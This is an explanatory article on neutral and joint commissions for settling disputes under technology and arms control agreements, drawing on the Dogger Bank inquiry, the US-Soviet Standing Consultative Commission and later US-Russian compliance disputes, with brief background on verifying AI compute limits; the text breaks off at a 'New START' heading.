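# Neutral and joint commissions for settling disputes under international technology agreements

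## What dispute bodies do and the forms they take

States that agree to limit a technology usually also agree on how to handle complaints about the limits. A dispute body is any group or person that hears those complaints, whether permanently or for a single case. It can be two delegations meeting directly, a panel of outsiders, one engineer, or a council of several dozen governments.

Suppose two states have agreed to declare every data centre above a certain size. One state's satellite photographs a large hall under construction beside a power station in the other, with cooling equipment on the roof. The hall has not been declared. The government building it replies that the hall is empty and that the agreement covers only working data centres.

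### Four separate jobs

People often confuse four tasks in a dispute like this. Verification is collecting and checking evidence about how much electricity the hall draws and what is inside it. Interpretation is deciding what the text means, such as whether "data centre" includes an empty building designed to become one, which no photograph can show. A compliance finding combines the two in a formal conclusion on whether the state has met its obligation. Enforcement is what other states then do in response, from a public protest to sanctions or withdrawal from the agreement.

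An agreement can cover one of these thoroughly and barely address another. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, address only verification, which they define as checking that all parties follow the agreed rules. They leave aside whether the rules are the right ones. Proof that a developer stayed under a limit on computation, for example, does not show whether the limit reduces the danger.

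They also describe a case that verification alone cannot resolve, in which a cheating state refuses to cooperate with inspectors, who then have no direct evidence of the violation. The parties can agree to presume guilt from the refusal or to treat the refusal as a breach in its own right. Either approach requires a rule about compliance findings, which better sensors would not supply. Baker and colleagues are also wary of monitoring mechanisms that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any use for enforcement.

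### Methods, from talks to judgment

Article 33 of the United Nations Charter lists the peaceful means by which states may settle disputes, and the United Nations' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992) describes how each works. The table lists these means roughly from least to most binding, and adds expert determination, which some treaties use but Article 33 does not name.

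| Method | What happens | Who controls the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultation | The parties talk, with no outsider present | The parties |
| Inquiry | A commission or a single investigator establishes disputed facts and reports | The parties, who may disregard the report unless they agreed otherwise |
| Mediation | An outsider whom both sides accept proposes terms | The parties, since either can reject the terms |
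| Expert determination | A specialist answers a defined technical question | The expert, on that question only, if the parties agreed to be bound |
| Arbitration | Judges chosen by the parties decide on the basis of law | The tribunal, though the parties pick its members |
| Court judgment | A standing court decides | The court |

A University of London study guide on international courts makes the usual distinction between diplomatic means, where the parties keep control of the outcome, and adjudicatory means, where they give it up. In practice, treaty drafters vary how much control the parties keep. Under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, states can call for a special inquiry whose findings of fact are conclusive unless the parties agree otherwise. The convention also allows a panel of five experts to issue binding decisions on disputes about fisheries, navigation, marine research or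 the marine environment, while most other expert panels can only make recommendations.

A treaty can also require states to go through a procedure without binding them to its result. The Law of the Sea Convention provides for a form of compulsory conciliation, in which a commission examines the dispute and recommends terms. A state cannot stop the proceedings by ignoring the summons, but it can reject the recommendations. This has some appeal for an agreement between rivals because it puts facts and an outside opinion on record without requiring a great power to obey a foreign panel.

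States have been reluctant to go much further than that on matters involving their armed forces. The Law of the Sea Convention lets them exclude disputes about military activities from its binding procedures, and the United Nations handbook notes that negotiation settles most disputes of all kinds. Most disputes about a technology with obvious military uses will probably stay in the upper half of the table.

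### Who sits on the body

Dispute bodies that use the same method can differ in who sits on them. A joint commission consists only of representatives of the parties, usually in equal numbers. River treaties have long used joint commissions, and the United States and the Soviet Union created one, the Standing Consultative Commission, for their 1972 missile agreements. Members of a joint commission negotiate, and if they fail to agree, the matter goes back to their governments. Because neither side can outvote the other, each is protected from an adverse ruling, but either government can block a conclusion. The arrangement also keeps secrets between the two governments.

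On a neutral commission, the members who decide come from outside the dispute, even if each party also has a seat. One example is the fact-finding commission set up under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect victims of war. Unless the parties agree otherwise, its president appoints five members of a seven-person chamber after consulting the parties, and each side appoints one more. Such a body can reach a conclusion even if the state concerned objects.

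Parties who want a more limited process can appoint a neutral expert, a technical specialist from outside the dispute who decides one defined factual or engineering question. Governments can tolerate this arrangement because the expert's role is narrow. The narrow role also moves much of the argument earlier, to when the parties or someone else must decide which questions count as technical.

An elected council is made up of states. An organisation's full membership elects them, and the council judges compliance by vote. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, hears disputes about the aviation convention once negotiations have failed, and a losing party can appeal to an arbitral tribunal or the International Court of Justice. Most council members have no part in a given dispute, but they may not be neutral, because they have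 allies and trade interests and their representatives take instructions from their governments.

Whether one of these bodies is neutral depends on which of at least four senses of the word is meant. In the simplest sense, the person deciding is not a citizen of either party. Nationality is weak evidence of neutrality if one party chose the person, so the method of appointment also matters. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, each side in an inquiry named two commissioners by default, and those four chose a fifth. If they could not agree, a third state selected by the parties made the choice. A fallback like this keeps one party from blocking the commission by rejecting every candidate, provided the parties can agree on the third state.

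The parties to an inquiry or conciliation normally split its costs equally, while an international organisation usually pays for the secretariat of any inquiry it runs. Equal shares stop either side from buying influence, but a permanent body funded this way depends on both governments continuing to pay.

The last sense of neutrality is acceptance by both sides, which a mediator must have because nobody can impose mediation. It may matter most between rivals. There have been plenty of neutral people on lists. The United Nations created a Panel for Inquiry and Conciliation in 1949, but no state had used it by 1992. A later United Nations register of fact-finding experts held 189 nominations from 42 countries and then did not change for two decades. States seem to want either a say in choosing the outsider for the dispute at hand or a body tied to a particular treaty.

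In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Bilateral treaties had the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. They argue that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. That is plausible, but their figures cover only what treaties provide for, not how accused governments responded to the findings.

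### The Dogger Bank inquiry

The founding example of international fact-finding concerned an attack on fishing boats. In October 1904, during Russia's war with Japan, the Russian Baltic Fleet was crossing the North Sea on its way to the Far East. Russian agents had repeatedly warned its commander, Admiral Rozhdestvensky, of Japanese torpedo boats in European waters. On the night of 21–22 October, near the Dogger Bank, lookouts on his flagship thought they saw one, and the ships opened fire on trawlers from the English port of Hull. In ten to twelve minutes they killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one boat and damaged five others.

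Some British newspapers called for war. Britain threatened to use the Royal Navy to keep the Russian ships in the Spanish port of Vigo, according to The Conversation's article *Churkin's promise*. France suggested a commission of inquiry under the Hague Convention of 1899, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, and Britain and Russia signed terms on 25 November.

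The declaration, as published by the UK Foreign Office (1904), provided for five commissioners. Britain, Russia, France and the United States each chose one of their own senior naval officers, and the four were to agree on a fifth. The Spectator (1904) reported that if they could not agree, Emperor Francis Joseph of Austria-Hungary would name the fifth, a duty he had already accepted. The fifth commissioner was Hermann von Spaun, an Austro-Hungarian admiral.

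Their terms required the commissioners to establish the facts and also to report where responsibility lay and how much blame attached to the subjects of either country. *International Commissions of Inquiry and the North Sea Incident* (2016), an article in the European Journal of International Law, uses this mandate to argue that lawyers are wrong to think such commissions were traditionally limited to fact-finding. In the terms used above, the commissioners handled both the evidence and something close to a compliance finding, but had no power of enforcement.

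The commissioners sat in Paris from January 1905, and the hearings looked much like a trial. British and Russian representatives cross-examined each other's witnesses and experts. Russia maintained that Japanese torpedo boats had been at the scene. The commissioners' report, which the American ambassador in London forwarded to Washington, is awkward for that account because it records that another Russian division had passed the same fishing fleet shortly before (reproduced in Choate (1905), *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*). That division's admiral turned a searchlight on the nearest trawlers, saw that they were harmless and sailed on.

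A majority of the five commissioners found that no torpedo boats had been nearby, that the firing was unjustifiable and that Admiral Rozhdestvensky was responsible. The Russian commissioner recorded his dissent. Shell hits on the Russian cruiser Aurora suggested that the fleet might first have fired on one of its own ships, but the commissioners offered this only as a supposition and admitted they could not explain why the firing to port had continued. All five agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile and that the admiral had tried to spare any boat he recognised as a trawler. They closed by declaring that their findings cast no "discredit upon the military qualities or the humanity" of him or his men.

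*The North Sea Outrage*, a press account preserved in Papers Past, describes how the commissioners reached their finding. The British admiral drafted the statement that there had been no torpedo boats, the American supported it and von Spaun accepted it. The Russian wanted the report to say at least that suspicious ships had been present. The French admiral, whose government was Russia's ally, would say only that nothing was certain. Officers from outside the dispute therefore settled the decisive fact. A joint commission with one British and one Russian member would presumably have split evenly on it.

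Russia accepted the report and paid about £65,000 (then about $300,000), although the findings did not require it to. The two governments split the commission's expenses equally. In March, a British minister told Parliament that, as far as he knew, the payment closed the matter (Hansard, 1905). The process took three months from signature to report.

The prospect of an inquiry probably gave both governments a way to step back, and the report's careful wording later seems to have made it easier for Russia to pay. Contemporaries credited the commission with preventing a war, but the report itself deserves less credit, because the British government had told its navy on 11 November that the crisis was over, two weeks before anyone signed the terms of the inquiry. The case was also relatively easy because the admirals were examining the events of a single past night, with damaged boats in port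 and willing witnesses. A state accused under a technology agreement, by contrast, may have a continuing secret programme to protect. Governments have used this trial-like form of inquiry only a handful of times since, always for attacks on civilian vessels.

### Terms for disputes over AI

An AI model acquires its abilities in a training run, a long computation that repeatedly adjusts the model to fit large amounts of data. Baker and colleagues propose that states oversee large-scale computing, which involves thousands of specialised chips working for months. Their scheme would not cover smaller runs.

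The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An agreement could set a ceiling in FLOP, and the parties could then disagree about how to count them.

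AI chips are processors that carry out very many such operations in parallel. Developers house them in data centres that need a lot of power and cooling, and other states can look for signs of this. The difficulty, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues note, is that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, often many billions of them, and they determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. A government could therefore have good reason to keep inspectors away from them even if it had broken no rule.

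No agreement yet limits AI development between the leading powers, although the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI in September 2026.

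## How a joint commission of two rivals works

The Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body of the United States and the Soviet Union, handled complaints about the two agreements of May 1972 that first limited their nuclear missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against incoming missiles, and the Interim Agreement capped the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

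Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side monitored the other by national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and other remote methods), and each promised not to interfere with the other's methods or deliberately hide things from them. A satellite photograph can show a new hole in the ground but may not show what it is for. American negotiators had expected problems of this kind. When the talks opened in late 1969, more than two years before the agreements were reached, they proposed a permanent body to deal with them.

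### Charter and rules

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) reproduces the commission's founding texts and secret testimony from two men who had led its American side. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty gave the commission seven tasks. The parties were to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", volunteer information, discuss unintended interference with national technical means, agree how and when to destroy surplus ABM equipment, and consider changes in the strategic situation, amendments and further limits on arms. Including ambiguous situations let a government ask about unusual activity without first alleging a breach.

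Each side had a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it wanted. Sidney Graybeal, the first regular American commissioner, had spent fourteen years at the CIA working on foreign missiles, and his deputy was a brigadier general. The Soviet commissioner was a general, G. I. Ustinov, and his deputy was a diplomat, Viktor Karpov. The commissioners met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either could call an extra session.

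The regulations of May 1973 contained nine short rules. The commissioners took turns in the chair. They were to tell each other in advance, where possible, which topics they planned to raise, but either could raise anything within the commission's remit at a meeting. Each government paid its own costs. Rule 8 kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners expressly consented to publication. The rules set no deadline for answering a complaint and did not provide for votes.

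The commissioners could do little without instructions from their capitals. The American minutes in the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974) describe the night of 18 June 1974, when rules for scrapping old launchers were nearly ready. Karpov, on the Soviet side, telephoned Graybeal, on the American side, at half past ten because word had just arrived from Moscow. They met at eleven, settled a paragraph on which shipyards could dismantle submarines, and met again after two in the morning to initial the documents. Instructions from Washington could take longer. In *SCC NSDM* (April 1974), White House aides Lodal and Sonnenfeld warned Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that the American representative had been in session for over two weeks without instructions, while the Soviets were ready to talk.

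### One complaint from start to finish

The Interim Agreement banned both sides from starting to build new fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. In 1973 American intelligence found silos of an unfamiliar design under construction at Soviet missile sites. If the silos were for missiles, the Soviet Union was breaking the agreement.

American intelligence analysts first compared such a discovery with the text of the agreements. A committee of the agencies involved then drew up options, and the President decided whether to raise the matter. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told senators that the criteria were mostly common sense. A complaint had to relate to the terms of an agreement. It should not be trivial, expose intelligence sources or take up more intelligence work than it was worth. Beyond that, officials decided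 case by case.

Senator John Glenn objected that a president who had just campaigned for a treaty would not want to reveal violations, and that Congress did not receive the minutes of the committee that prepared the decision. Graybeal replied that an administration that believed in its treaty would raise problems early, because delaying a complaint would do the treaty more harm. Graybeal may have been right about the incentive, but nobody outside the executive branch could force a complaint onto the agenda.

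The two governments first exchanged several notes about the silos. The Soviets said the silos were launch-control posts, from which crews would command missiles in other silos, and that American satellites could confirm this. President Ford then approved instructions for Graybeal, which Kissinger (1975) sent out on 25 January in *National Security Decision Memorandum 283*. Graybeal was to point out that the silos were large enough to hold an ICBM, that their doors opened quickly enough to launch one, and that the sites already had control posts. He was to suggest that the Soviets destroy the old post at each site within six months of finishing the new one, and fit future silos with doors that would prevent a launch. He was also to say that the United States was not accusing the Soviets of a violation.

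The session opened three days later and lasted until 13 February, according to the list of meetings in the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). The Soviets repeated their earlier answer. Ford's senior advisers reviewed the result on 5 March, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1975). William Colby, the CIA director, estimated that the Soviets would need six months to replace a post's equipment with a missile. With one such silo in each group, conversion might eventually give them about 150 extra missiles. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this would be a very expensive way to disguise launchers, since the silos had tunnels, underground buildings and extensive electronics. Senator Henry Jackson, a critic of SALT, wanted to know how anyone could prove that the silos would never become launchers. Colby said they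 could not prove it. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, expected the answer to become clear as the Soviets finished building.

After further talks in 1975 and 1976 and another review of the intelligence, the Americans were satisfied that the silos were serving as control posts. They closed the case in early 1977 but kept watching the silos. The complaint had taken over three years from discovery to closure, and it ended without a finding or proof of how the silos would be used in the future.

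### Three complaints that changed behaviour

The SA-5 was a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system. The ABM Treaty prohibited both sides from testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", since a country could otherwise build a missile defence and call it air defence. American negotiators had tried to clarify the phrase in a unilateral statement in April 1972. Under that statement, a radar counted as tested in an ABM mode if, for example, it took measurements on a target vehicle re-entering the atmosphere. The statement exempted radars used to keep a test range safe or to record what happened on it.

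In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking ballistic missiles on their way down to a Soviet ABM test range. Colby told Ford it was the closest thing to a technical violation they had. Kissinger noted that the Soviets might be breaking the treaty while staying within the American statement about it. When Graybeal raised the matter in February 1975, the Soviets denied testing any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and said the treaty did not limit range instrumentation. The tracking stopped soon afterwards. The Soviets may have finished their tests, but the timing suggests that the complaint had some effect.

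The clearest breach of the decade was of a rule the commissioners had written themselves. The Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union have more than 740 submarine launchers, up to 950, only if it scrapped older launchers in exchange. The commissioners' procedures of July 1974 required dismantling to start by the time the new submarine began sea trials and, for a replaced ICBM launcher, to finish within four months of that date. At a silo, workers had to remove the missiles and launch equipment, dismantle or destroy the doors, door rails and launch tube, and leave the hole open for six months.

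The Soviets were due to have dismantled 51 launchers by early 1976, but they were late with 41 of them. The Americans decided to complain, but the Soviets admitted the delay first. They promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more replacement submarines begin sea trials until then. According to the State Department's report of July 1979, they met both conditions. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, believed that only the top Soviet leadership could have authorised the admission. The procedures probably made the delay easier to admit than to hide, because each side had to report its dismantling at the start of every regular session and the other could check the report by satellite.

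Graybeal called this the only violation he knew of. A CIA colleague, Raymond McCrory, said the Soviets had missed a deadline in the procedures, but there was no evidence that they had ever had more working launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether missing the deadline was at least a technical breach of the agreement itself. McCrory answered that he was not a lawyer. Graybeal thought the procedures were as binding as any other international agreement, but neither government could take the question to anyone for a ruling.

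The United States also had to change its practices. Since 1962, American crews had covered their Minuteman ICBM silos with shelters during construction work to keep the weather out. The early shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet. From 1973, the crews used prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Four to twelve of these were in place at a time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets complained that this was deliberate concealment. Graybeal later described it as their only real and legitimate concern.

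In his instructions of January 1975, Ford treated the shelters partly as a bargaining chip. The Americans would modify their use if the Soviets helped to clear up the other ambiguities. (Graybeal, who had received those instructions, told the senators in 1979 that linking one complaint to another was a mistake.) In early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half. The Soviets said they still could not see properly, and the Americans answered that they had done enough. The Soviets then raised the matter in the negotiations for a second treaty, SALT II, where they argued that the shelters made it harder to tell Minuteman missiles with one warhead from those with several. The Americans gave up the shelters in May 1979, and the two sides wrote a ban on such covers into the new treaty.

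### A definition nobody had agreed

The two governments broadly agreed on the facts about the SS-19, a new Soviet ICBM. The Interim Agreement barred them from converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the negotiators never agreed on what a heavy missile was. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced that it would count as heavy any missile "significantly" larger than the biggest existing light one. The Soviets rejected this at once, and the Americans never told them what "significantly" meant.

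The two sides had agreed that silos could grow by no more than 10–15%. Soviet designers stayed within that limit, but by making some silos deeper and using the space better, they produced a missile much larger than the SS-11 it was to replace. Kissinger told Ford in his briefing paper for the March meeting that the United States had little legal basis for alleging a violation (Kissinger, 1975, *Meeting of the National Security Council*). Schlesinger agreed that the Soviets had broken only the American statement, and said that such statements "make you feel good, but not much else."

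Graybeal raised the SS-19 anyway, mainly to help secure a better definition in SALT II. The commissioners then dropped the subject because the SALT II negotiators were already working on it, and Graybeal thought that a government negotiating the same point in two places was likely to "buy the same horse twice". The treaty separated light from heavy missiles by launch weight and throw-weight, the payload a missile can carry. It set the upper limit for light missiles at the SS-19, so the United States ended up accepting that missile.

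More detail in the original text might not have prevented this. Kissinger and Graybeal both warned that very precise rules encourage each side to design around them, which is roughly what the Soviets did with the silo limit.

### The record of the 1970s

The State Department's report covers fourteen complaints, eight American and six Soviet. The table gives the nine not described above.

| Raised by | Complaint | Outcome |
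| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Growing concealment of Soviet strategic weapons programmes | By early 1975 American analysts no longer saw it expanding |
| United States | Soviet report that surplus ABM test launchers had gone, when several did not fully meet the procedures | The Americans asked for accurate notices in future |
| United States | New ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula | The Soviets confirmed the site as a test range, and the commission clarified the rules for new ranges |
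| United States | Net over a test silo, 1977 | The Soviets said the agreement did not cover it, then removed the net |
| Soviet Union | 177 disused Atlas and Titan-I launchers | The Americans described their condition, and SALT II excluded them |
| Soviet Union | Large radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | The Americans explained its purpose and believed this removed the concern |
| Soviet Union | Incomplete dismantling of an ABM site in Montana | The Americans showed before-and-after photographs |
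| Soviet Union | New American early-warning radars, 1978 | The Americans supplied technical details, and the Soviets took note |
| Soviet Union | Press leaks and American publication of compliance reports | Each side restated its view |

Buchheim concluded that in every case the Americans raised, either the Soviets had stopped the activity or later information had resolved the concern. This was the American government's assessment of its own work, made while it was asking the Senate to approve SALT II. The even balance of complaints is also weaker evidence of how each side behaved than it seems. Buchheim said the Soviets insisted on roughly equal numbers of topics, and would find something to raise whenever their own conduct was getting too much attention. Graybeal thought they had brought up the Atlas and Titan launchers partly to keep the numbers even.

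The commission spent most of its time on procedures, such as those for replacing ABM equipment and for sending urgent messages under a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental war. Complaints took up only a small fraction. Graybeal estimated that the Americans got about 80% of what they first asked for in the 1974 dismantling rules. Agreeing on procedures helped with later disputes, because it is easier to tell whether a launcher is being dismantled late when the rules set a date.

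### The argument over private proceedings

Buchheim thought the privacy rule had drawbacks, but he credited it with much of the commission's success because the Soviets would tolerate almost any form of address in private. The word "cheating" came up in the sessions, but the Soviets reacted badly to it in public, as most governments would. He said that on compliance, the Americans were preoccupied with catching cheats and the Soviets with not being called liars around the world.

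Graybeal added that privacy gave an accused government time to explain an odd-looking site before outsiders concluded that the agreements were failing. Privacy also helped protect intelligence. The Americans had to describe what they had seen without revealing how they had seen it or what they had missed, and an intelligence officer sat with the delegation to advise on this. Graybeal believed that Soviet uncertainty about American surveillance was one of the best deterrents to cheating.

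The commission's secrecy also weakened public trust, and Buchheim admitted that he had no complete answer to this problem. Six congressional committees received any understandings the commission reached, but the public generally learned only when sessions opened and closed and on which days the commissioners had met. Meanwhile, Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, was accusing the Soviets in Reader's Digest of flagrant violations, and the columnist Jack Anderson wrote that they had lied about finishing the late dismantling in June 1976. Muskie observed that people will believe a specific charge over a general assurance. Officials deleted parts of Graybeal's reply to Anderson before publishing the hearing, which somewhat supports Muskie's point.

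Graybeal favoured keeping a complaint private while it was open and reconsidering publication once it was settled. That seems the better rule, and some evidence suggests it was workable. The United States published a compliance report in February 1978. The Soviets objected the next month, but they kept coming to Geneva, and the sixteenth session was under way when Buchheim testified in September 1979. Graybeal also maintained that the negotiators of rule 8 had made clear that neither commissioner could veto publication by the other's government.

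### Ambiguities and violations

Officials in the Reagan administration had a more basic objection. In 1983 an American satellite found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which they considered a flagrant breach of the ABM Treaty. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* (March 1985), Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, dismissed the commission as "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and said, "The problem is violations." He also argued that the Carter administration had settled its complaints by accepting treaty violations the Soviets had already committed.

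This goes too far as a judgment on the 1970s. The SS-19 comes closest to his description, but even there the Soviets had acted against an American statement, not the agreement. The secret papers from 1975 also match what officials later said in public. Kissinger told Ford that there was no evidence of any violation of the agreements' basic provisions. He had a motive to say so, because he wanted a second treaty and feared that Jackson would use the complaints to defeat it. But when Schlesinger and Colby reviewed the cases with him, neither claimed a clear violation.

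Perle was right about the limits of the commission's powers. It could not rule that a government had broken its word, fine it or order it to tear anything down. If one side built something deliberately and stood by its explanation, the other could only repeat the complaint or take it to a higher level. In a statement quoted in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, President Reagan said that neither extensive exchanges in the commission nor his own conversations with Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviets to correct their violations.

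Defenders of the commission replied that the administration had stopped using it properly. Halsted, a former official of the American arms control agency, wrote in *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record* (1986) that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had ordered the American commissioner to do nothing there except accuse the Soviets and forbidden him to explore questionable practices with them. Halsted was a committed supporter of SALT and cited no document for this, but Weinberger was openly contemptuous of the commission, which he had called "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". If he did give such an order, nothing in the nine rules prevented it, because each commissioner answered only to his own government.

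## Four hard cases in the US-Russian commissions

The Soviet Union conceded the Krasnoyarsk complaint in 1989, after Reagan had left office. By then the two governments were adding new treaties, each with its own joint commission. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 created the Special Verification Commission. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 created the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START, in 2010, created the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Inspectors now supplemented satellite monitoring, but each government still judged the other's compliance for itself.

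In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, Podvig and Woolf (2019) studied three disputes under these treaties and concluded that the outcome depended less on technical questions than on how committed both governments were to arms control. The breakdown of New START, which came after they wrote, is a fourth case for testing this conclusion.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

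The ABM Treaty let each side build large early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. A radar in the interior could track attacking missiles as they flew over the country and guide interceptors towards them. The rule therefore kept either side from building the core of a nationwide missile defence and presenting it as an early-warning system.

The radar near Krasnoyarsk was deep inside Siberia and did not face outward. Soviet officials had apparently picked the site for convenience. They argued that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and they offered a definition of "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk. The radar's military value was small. The Soviets had plainly built it for early warning, and it was unsuitable for directing a missile defence.

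American officials complained about the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1983 and made the accusation public the following year. The Soviets responded by complaining about new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales Moor in England, both outside American territory. Podvig and Woolf think this complaint had some technical merit, but the Soviets never got the United States to drop its complaint in exchange for dropping theirs. In *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, a Russian commentary on their paper, Stefanovich considers the difference in prominence between the two complaints important to the story.

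In 1987 the Soviets let three members of the US Congress visit the site. The visitors largely agreed that the radar could not run a missile defence, but they found that its location and direction conflicted with the treaty, and they doubted that it would be much use for watching space. Soviet representatives also had to concede in the commission that it would not be much use for watching space, according to Podvig's 2002 interview with Viktor Koltunov, Russia's representative there.

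Both governments had political reasons for their actions. The Americans made the accusation public shortly after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a national missile defence plan that was itself incompatible with the ABM Treaty. The radar gave the administration an answer to its critics. Later, American officials reportedly told the Soviets that it would be hard to conclude START, or get it through the Senate, while the dispute continued. Stefanovich adds that Moscow wanted to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty because a withdrawal would have cleared the way for Reagan's plan.

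The Soviets suggested freezing construction or converting the radar to another use. The Americans insisted that they dismantle it, and Gorbachev agreed in a September 1989 letter to President Bush. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, as the treaty allowed.

### The RS-24 missile

START prohibited either side from adding warheads to an existing type of ICBM. It also required any new type to differ substantially from the old ones, so that a government could not evade the rule by renaming a missile.

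Russia more or less did this. In the 2000s the only ICBM it was producing was the Topol-M, which carried a single warhead, while its older multiple-warhead missiles were nearing the end of their service lives. Russian engineers put multiple warheads on the Topol-M, and the government declared the result a new type, the RS-24. It first flew on 29 May 2007. *Second test launch of RS-24* (2007), a report on the December test, describes it as a multiple-warhead version of the Topol-M. Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally count as a violation, and arguably a militarily important one, since it allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed.

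Inspectors were supposed to be able to tell a new type of missile from an old one by visible differences related to its function, but these two missiles had none. On 5 December 2007 the two sides in the commission recorded a solution, which the U.S. Department of Defense has published. The RS-24's launch canister, the tube that holds the missile, would have a removable red section on its front end and a four-digit number painted on its side. Russia described these as "external and functional differences". These features let the Americans tell the canisters apart as they left the Votkinsk factory, which START placed under continuous monitoring.

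Podvig and Woolf infer that Washington made a political decision not to pursue the matter, and they say it never became a compliance concern. That may be slightly too strong, since the U.S. State Department's *Cable 09STATE55556* (2009), a leaked set of instructions for a later session, lists American "concerns" about Russia's declaration of a prototype of a new type of ICBM, probably the RS-24. Still, the Americans did not let the issue delay the next treaty. New START, whose text appears in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), names the RS-24 among Russia's existing missiles. It also limits total warheads and lets each side decide how to distribute them, so the old question no longer arose.

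### The 9M729 cruise missile

The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991. The treaty still allowed missiles of any range for ships and aircraft, and it allowed tests of those missiles from a fixed launcher on land. Inspections ended in May 2001, after which each side could monitor the other only through its national technical means.

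The American case rested on two sets of test flights, which Coats, then head of American intelligence, described in a late 2018 briefing, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a naval missile. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each set of flights looked permissible separately, but together they allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon.

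The dispute therefore depended on whether the two missiles were the same. By all indications, Podvig and Woolf write, the United States had convincing evidence that they were. It showed some of that evidence to NATO allies but never released it to Russia or the public. It did give Russia other information. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* lists the designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. The United States did not name the missile until late 2017.

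Russia then acknowledged that the 9M729 existed. It described the missile as an upgrade of one from its shorter-range Iskander-M system and said it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017. Accounts differ on Russia's position on the flights from the fixed launcher. Coats said Moscow refused to answer questions about them, while Podvig and Woolf understood Russia to be claiming that those flights involved another missile.

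The Special Verification Commission played little part in this and did not meet between 2003 and 2016. Russia had complaints about American target missiles and armed drones, and Stefanovich reports Moscow's view that the commission lapsed because Washington was not prepared to address them. American officials first raised the cruise missile with Russia in 2013 and published the accusation in July 2014, but the commission did not hold a session on it until November 2016. It held a second in December 2017, and Russia continued to deny the charge. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump to Withdraw the United States* counted more than 30 meetings in nearly six years, so nearly all of them took place outside the commission.

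The Obama administration wanted Russia to admit a violation, even an inadvertent one, and commit to correcting it. Russian leaders would not, and they could claim not to know what correction the Americans would accept. In December 2017 the Trump administration still called the treaty a pillar of international security. Ten months later Trump announced that he would leave it, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty.

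At a last meeting in Geneva in January 2019, according to press reports, Russia offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not fly the prohibited distance if the United States showed that its Mk-41 missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The US Navy fires cruise missiles from Mk-41 launchers at sea. The Americans refused and demanded that Russia destroy the 9M729 and its launchers. Andrea Thompson, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that an inspection would not confirm how far the missile could travel. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

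Later events gave some support to both sides' complaints. Stefanovich points out that the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile from an Mk-41 launcher shortly after the treaty ended. In October 2025 a senior Ukrainian official told Reuters that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August and that one had flown 1,200 kilometres (*Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty*, 2025). Ukraine is at war with Russia, and Russian engineers could have changed the missile after 2019, but the report makes Moscow's figure of 480 kilometres harder to believe. Russia's voluntary moratorium on deploying such missiles had ended in August 2025 (The Moscow Times, *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine*, 2025).

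### New START

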